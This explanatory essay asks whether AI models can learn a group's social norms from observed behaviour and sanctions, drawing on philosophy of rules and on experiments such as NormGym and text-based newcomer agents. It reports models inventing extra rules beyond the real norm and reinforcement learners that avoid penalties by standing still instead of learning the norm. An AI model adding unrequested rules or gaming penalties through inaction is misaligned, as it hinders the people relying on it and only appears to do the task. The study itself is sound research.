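One alternative is to keep the recordings on each device and let every agent learn only from the sanctions it experiences, although the CNM groups did worse that way than with the public record. Another is to store a short description of each event, such as "the second car went first", and delete the video. This would protect people better, but somebody would have to decide in advance which facts to keep, and a learner couldn't discover a norm that depends on the facts left out.

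## If behaviour and sanctions are all visible, will the rule be learned?

Suppose a newcomer could watch recordings of every service in a village church over the past ten years. The men take off their hats at the door, and the few times one forgets, somebody frowns at him. The newcomer sees everything except what people think. Philosophers have long disputed whether such a record can settle which rule the villagers follow. Recent experiments test the more practical question of whether AI models find a group's rule when they can see almost everything its members do.

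### Habits, rules and expectations

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described an observer of this kind in *The Concept of Law* (1961) and called the observer's perspective the "extreme" external point of view. Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* explains that this observer ignores people's beliefs and attitudes, and records only how often they comply and whether sanctions follow when they do not. Such an observer can predict that a man who keeps his hat on will be frowned at, but the villagers also treat the rule as a reason to take the hat off and a justification for the frown.

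Hart named three differences between a social rule and a shared habit. When a group has a rule, its members criticise people who break it, regard this criticism as legitimate, and treat the behaviour as a standard for everyone. People can share a habit without noticing it. Only the criticism is directly visible, but Shapiro suggests that its legitimacy has an outward sign: nobody criticises the critics. A learner could use this sign. For example, if the group punished a CNM agent for firing selfishly at a rival, a learner that linked the punishment to the shot would have reason not to count the shot as disapproval.

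Cristina Bicchieri's account makes the observer's task harder because it bases norms on what people expect others to do and to approve of. Everyone in two towns might carry an umbrella in the rain, but for different reasons. In one town, people only want to stay dry and would carry an umbrella whatever their neighbours did. In the other, they would rather get wet but believe that their neighbours expect them to carry one. If nobody in either town has ever gone without an umbrella, an observer would see the same thing in both. The towns would behave differently only if people's expectations changed.

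On Bicchieri's account, a norm can also exist without anyone following it. Visitors to a park may all be willing to take their litter home if others do, but all drop it because they think nobody else will bother. A complete recording of the park would then show no sign of the norm.

### How many rules fit the same record

Even an observer who knows that a rule exists may be unable to tell which rule it is. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) sets out the usual objection to the view that norms are just regularities in behaviour, which is that any finite series of acts fits infinitely many norms. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known statement of this objection. Kripke imagines somebody who has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition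 when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. For 68 plus 57, addition gives 125 and quaddition gives 5. In the same way, ten years of church services fit both "take off your hat in church" and "take off your hat in church until 2040".

Quaddition is contrived, but real norms can also match on the cases a newcomer has seen and differ on the next one. Nichols (2026), in *Moral Learning*, gives the example of marriage between first cousins. Parts of Korea forbid it altogether. In parts of south India, it is wrong to marry a parallel cousin (the child of one's mother's sister or father's brother) but not a cross-cousin (the child of one's mother's brother or father's sister). A newcomer who sees a community condemn one marriage between parallel cousins cannot tell which of these rules the community has.

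The philosopher Robert Brandom accepts that regularities alone cannot determine a norm, and looks instead at what people treat as correct or incorrect, including through sanctions. But sanctions are behaviour too, so a regular pattern of them cannot determine a norm either. A record of frowns at people in hats fits a rule against wearing hats, but it also fits a rule against wearing them until 2040. Sanctions can also be mistaken, as when somebody frowns at a man after mistaking his bandage for a hat.

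Vinitsky and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they define a transgression by the group's past sanctions on similar acts, but that definition still depends on which acts count as similar. Two marriages between first cousins are similar under the Korean rule but may not be under the south Indian one.

### What narrows the choice

A norm learner can succeed without answering Kripke's sceptical argument about rule-following. It only needs to judge likely cases as the group does, and most of the rules that fit its evidence may give the same answers in those cases.

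Sanctions help by supplying negative evidence. A justified sanction rules out every candidate rule that permits the act. If the group punishes all violations, an unpunished act also rules out every candidate that forbids it. A standard result in learning theory shows how quickly this can work. Suppose a learner has a list of *N* candidate rules that includes the true one, and it picks any candidate that fits *m* independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its verdicts will be wrong in no more than a share ε of new cases of the same kind, provided that:

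*m* ≥ (1/ε) [ln *N* + ln(1/δ)]

For 50 candidate rules, 691 examples are enough to make the error at most 1% with 95% probability. Doubling the list to 100 requires only about 70 more. But the result assumes a finite list, so something must already have excluded rules like "until 2040". And if fewer than 1% of examples are violations, a rule that never identifies any would also have an error below 1%.

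Learners can also narrow the choice by preferring some rules to others. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that people learn moral rules partly by using the "size principle", which researchers first used to explain how children learn words. Under this principle, a narrow rule gains support when every example falls within it. Suppose parallel cousins and cross-cousins marry equally often. A ban on all first-cousin marriages then covers twice as many couples as a ban on parallel-cousin marriages alone. If the newcomer sees a random sample of condemned marriages, each parallel-cousin marriage in it doubles the odds in favour of the narrower ban. After five such cases, the odds are 32 times what they were, even if the newcomer has never seen cross-cousins marry without objection.

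Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, studied how people infer whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults examples of people from unfamiliar groups breaking an invented rule. The adults used the statistical pattern of the examples to judge whether the rule applied to only one group or to others too. Among 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds did the same, but younger children did not.

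Such preferences work best when the whole group shares them. Villagers who generalise from frowns in the same way will mostly agree on whether a baseball cap is acceptable in church, even if nobody has ever worn one there. An outsider, or an AI model, may have a different sense of which rules are simple or natural, and so may learn every past case correctly but still misjudge the cap.

### A newcomer in a simulated café

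NormGym gives a newcomer nearly everything that Hart's observer could record. Li and colleagues place the newcomer in a café with other agents, six to ten in all, whose orange, green or blue shirts show their social group. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. At each of 200 steps, the AI model controlling the newcomer receives a picture and a written description of the scene, chooses a move, and updates a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer has violations to learn from.

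The model then takes 300 tests, during which it cannot revise its final statement. Each norm has six tests, three in the café and three in another place, such as a library or bank. Li and colleagues arranged every test so that an agent taking the shortest route would break the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without any violation. The table gives the percentage of joint successes in the café.

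| Family of norms | Number | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Do not leave by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100.0 |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 84.8 |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 |
| Allocation | 11 | Use the door assigned to your shirt colour | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 |
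| All | 50 | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it was told the norm, so most of its failures happened because it hadn't learned the norm rather than because it couldn't follow it. Moving to an unfamiliar place made little difference. Claude Opus 5 scored 51.3% there and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.7%. Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. Nobody appears to have published NormGym scores for the newer models that have replaced the strongest ones tested.

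Norms that depend on more of the history do not consistently get lower scores. The shape of a queue is visible in a single picture once a few agents are waiting, yet queues were GPT-5.6 Sol's weakest family. It did better on procedure norms, which depend on the clock or on an agent's earlier moves. Claude Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern. Each family has only 33 to 48 tests in the café, so differences of a few points mean little, but the differences here are much larger.

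A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the failures. Ten agents can make up to 2,000 moves in 200 steps, well above the 691 examples calculated for 50 candidates. That calculation is only a rough guide here, because an agent's successive moves are not independent and the models did not have the list of norms.

People apparently can learn these norms, but the human score of 88% counts only the best performance on each one. Li and colleagues had fifty people each try two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each norm. If each person had a 41% chance of mastering any given norm, about 88% of the norms would be mastered by at least one of the four people who tried them. The score therefore shows that most of the norms are learnable, which was its purpose, but a typical person might do no better than Claude Opus 5.

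Learning by trial and error worked much worse. Li and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement learner on each norm for a million steps. The penalty for each violation was twice the reward for reaching a goal. Two versions achieved joint success in only 8.0% and 12.7% of the café tests. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the learners completed nearly all their tasks but usually broke the norm. With the penalties, they spent about 55% of their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the tests they waited the whole time. Standing still avoids most sanctions, and an agent can learn to do it without learning any norm.

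### Learning from one's own mistakes and from other people's

Li and colleagues tracked how the models' stated beliefs changed over the 200 steps to see what the models learned from. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after somebody else's, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. The human participants, by contrast, mostly said they had relied on watching others, or on both that and their own experience.

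In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, the other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction, but the model kept its belief until one of its own moves drew a penalty at step 96. The model failed to use available evidence against its rule, whereas Kripke's problem is about rules that fit all the evidence.

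The design of the memory may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of evidence. Each model could consult only the last ten steps, its latest belief, and up to five older steps that had involved a sanction. The written memory marked sanctions on the newcomer, but a sanction on another agent appeared only as a red X in that step's picture, so the model had to notice it at once and write it down. A fairer comparison would record everyone's sanctions in the same way. The memory design is a weaker explanation for the 173 missed counterexamples, because about three occurred per step and each new picture showed that no X had appeared.

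The measure of belief is also imperfect, because GPT-5.6 Sol graded all the models' statements, including its own. Human reviewers agreed with 70% of a sample of 300 grades and disagreed with 14%.

A model can also succeed without knowing the exact norm. Claude Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules when the community had one. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 43% of the rules Claude Opus 5 stated as inventions and another 29% as mere repetitions of the task instructions. In a community that queued with a bend to the left, Claude Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to avoid. Joint success does not penalise needless caution as long as the agent reaches its goals, so a model with one right rule and three invented ones can still get full marks.

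A model may invent rules because it copies whatever the other agents happen to do. To test this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100% and gave all the background agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the norms, so imitation alone does not explain its success. It did worse on the other two, each of which banned using a particular door. In one of these cases, it inferred a rule about queueing and giving way from the pauses. The test used only norms the model had already mastered, so the habits might cause more errors on harder ones.

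Training on the task itself helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The table shows the results, in percentages, for the four kinds of training they compared.

| Training task | Score on that task, before and after | Joint success with new norms |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the norm from a list | 16.6 → 47.0 | 3.9 |
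| Choose a permitted and efficient move | 26.0 → 55.7 | 2.0 |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4 → 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Choose moves and judge those of others | 39.7 → 70.2 | 13.7 |

The model had no joint successes before training. The best result was seven successes in 51 tests (13.7%). After training, its stated beliefs still hardly changed in response to what other agents did. The model evidently learned each exercise but not how to combine the skills over a whole visit to the café. Only one small model was tested, so it is unclear whether a larger one would gain more from the same training.

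### Copying the rule and the habits together

In NormGym, a model has to interpret pictures and plan routes as well as learn a norm. Wynn and colleagues removed the first two demands by using only text. In their community, two AI agents discuss difficult exam questions and share their reasoning only with those who follow a hidden norm. If the newcomer breaks it, the others reply "No response." There are 48 norms, such as including a check mark, using the word "true" exactly twice, or writing "velmish" instead of "a". A message and the question it answers are enough to determine whether the message follows a given norm, so all 48 are identifiable in the sense used earlier.

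The newcomer is Gemma-3 4B, a small model. Over 50 questions, it starts by only observing and then takes part more and more often. With nothing but a memory of the last ten discussions, it mostly failed to follow the norms, and so did Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate component that edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

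| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match past conversations, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | States a rule based on how the members write, then applies it |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the norm is, then combines these estimates |
| Contrastive | Compares members' messages with newcomer messages that the group refused to answer |

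Results depended heavily on the model that powered the module. Across the four designs, the newcomer followed the norm 68.5% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, compared with 35.8% with Qwen3 8B and 34.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit was the most reliable design, averaging 61.4%. Newcomers followed norms that needed one small insertion 60.8% of the time, but followed those that required an exact count only 17.2% of the time. Some of these failures may come from the editing, since a model can correctly infer that "true" must appear twice and still produce the wrong number.

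The Theory of Mind module comes closest to Bicchieri's account, because it is meant to represent what group members believe. In a smaller test on six norms with Qwen3 8B, it followed the norm 20.0% of the time. Adding estimates of what the members thought about the newcomer raised this only to 21.1%, well within the margin of error. But these norms are about the wording of messages, so reasoning about beliefs may have been of little use.

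Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. For example, everyone might have to include a smiley face, while one member also writes in lower case. Newcomers that followed the norm more often also copied the habits more often. In one case, the Theory of Mind module correctly inferred that messages must include a lightning bolt, but it also listed a star and the words "side" and "velmish" as required.

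Copying everything is sensible when the extra behaviour does no harm, but it prevents the newcomer from discovering its mistake. A newcomer that includes both the lightning bolt and the star always gets a reply, so it never finds out that the star was unnecessary. Its early failures don't help either, because the messages the group refused contained neither symbol. To learn which symbol is required, the newcomer would have to leave out the star on purpose, or notice that members who never use it still get replies.

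Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying the habits would leave fewer words for everything else. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit. If the modules could tell the norm from the habits, they should have dropped the habits. But both norm-following and correct answers fell steeply in nearly every condition. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three models, both fell by more than half under all four designs.

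This result is weaker evidence about Direct Edit than about the other modules, because Direct Edit's model is instructed to match the patterns in past conversations, so it is following instructions when it copies a sonnet. The models in the Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules are instructed to find the minimal rule that explains the evidence, and they copied the habits too, though somewhat less. A preference for simple rules was supposed to help a learner choose among the many that fit, but instructing a model to have that preference was evidently not enough.

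### What children infer from a single act

Children also copy steps that plainly do nothing to achieve the goal, such as tapping a box before opening it. Psychologists call this over-imitation. Wynn and colleagues cite research suggesting that children do this because they take the step to be a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), people tend to identify, adopt and enforce the norms of their communities from an early age.

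Children can infer a rule from very little evidence. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) showed three-year-olds an adult doing something once, with no hint in words or behaviour that it was the right way to do it. Many of the children still treated it as a rule and objected when somebody else did it differently. By the standards of NormGym, these children were inventing rules, because they had seen no sanction and nothing in the scene distinguished a norm from a whim.

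The children and the models therefore make a similar first mistake, but Wynn and colleagues emphasise that the two respond differently when copying has a downside. The models went on copying, whereas the preschoolers in a 2016 study they cite, by Keupp and colleagues, copied fewer unnecessary actions. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because the children had a physical task and a downside they could see, while the models had to edit text within a word limit.

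The children's protests also show a willingness to enforce norms on others, which neither experiment with AI models measures. Nichols distinguishes thinking that people shouldn't do something from thinking that one is required to stop them. For Hart, accepting a rule includes criticising others who break it. The newcomers in NormGym and in the text discussions cannot sanction anyone, so their scores cannot show whether they would treat a norm as a standard for others or only as a way to avoid trouble.

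### Learning whose word counts

When inferring a rule from scattered reactions is hard, a newcomer might do better to find out who decides the rule. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) built an agent to do this. They use "classification institution" for any body that publicly declares which acts are acceptable, such as a chief, a council of elders or a court. An institution is authoritative if group members base their behaviour and sanctions on what it declares. The newcomer has to find out which institution, if any, is authoritative.

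The setting is a village called Skymeadow, where agents can harvest five kinds of fruit. At the start of each step, one or more chieftains announce which fruit to pick, and agents criticise one another for picking the wrong one. The newcomer runs on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Before it acts, its module predicts whether the community would criticise a possible action and whether each chieftain would. It then adjusts a weight for each chieftain according to how well that chieftain's verdicts match the community's.

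The module does this with the weighted majority algorithm, a standard method for deciding which of several advisers to trust. In a common version, all advisers start with the same weight, the learner follows the weighted vote, and an adviser loses half its weight each time it is wrong. If there are *n* advisers and the best one makes *k* mistakes, the learner makes at most about 2.41 (*k* + log₂ *n*) mistakes, however long it continues. With four chieftains, one of whom always matches the community, the learner makes at most four mistakes.

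In Sarkar and colleagues' first experiment, there was one chieftain, and the villagers all picked a different fruit from the chieftain's and criticised anyone who obeyed. With five villagers to learn from, an agent with the module almost completely stopped obeying the chieftain, while an agent without it often continued. With only one villager, even the agent with the module often obeyed. In the second experiment, the villagers followed one of several chieftains. The agent with the module picked that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time, while the agent without it often failed to settle on the right fruit. Each condition had only three runs, so small differences between conditions are unreliable.

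The approach greatly reduces the number of possibilities, because there are far fewer chieftains than rules. An agent that has learned whom to follow, rather than just "pick apples", will also still be right if the chieftain everyone follows switches from apples to plums. The approach partly avoids Kripke's problem too, since an institution can rule on a new case when it arises, so the past record does not have to settle it. The rulings themselves still need interpretation, which is easy when a chieftain names a fruit but much harder when a court forbids "unreasonable" noise.

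The experiment also made the authority easy to find. The villagers were simple programs that either all followed the same chieftain or all ignored the only chieftain there was. Unlike a frown, their criticism could name the chieftain the newcomer had disobeyed, which comes close to telling the newcomer who the authority is. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study in depth why agents would comply or punish.

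Above all, the method needs an institution that makes announcements. In a care home, it could help a robot find out whether the staff enforce the notice about the television, but not how close to stand to a resident, because there is probably no notice about that.
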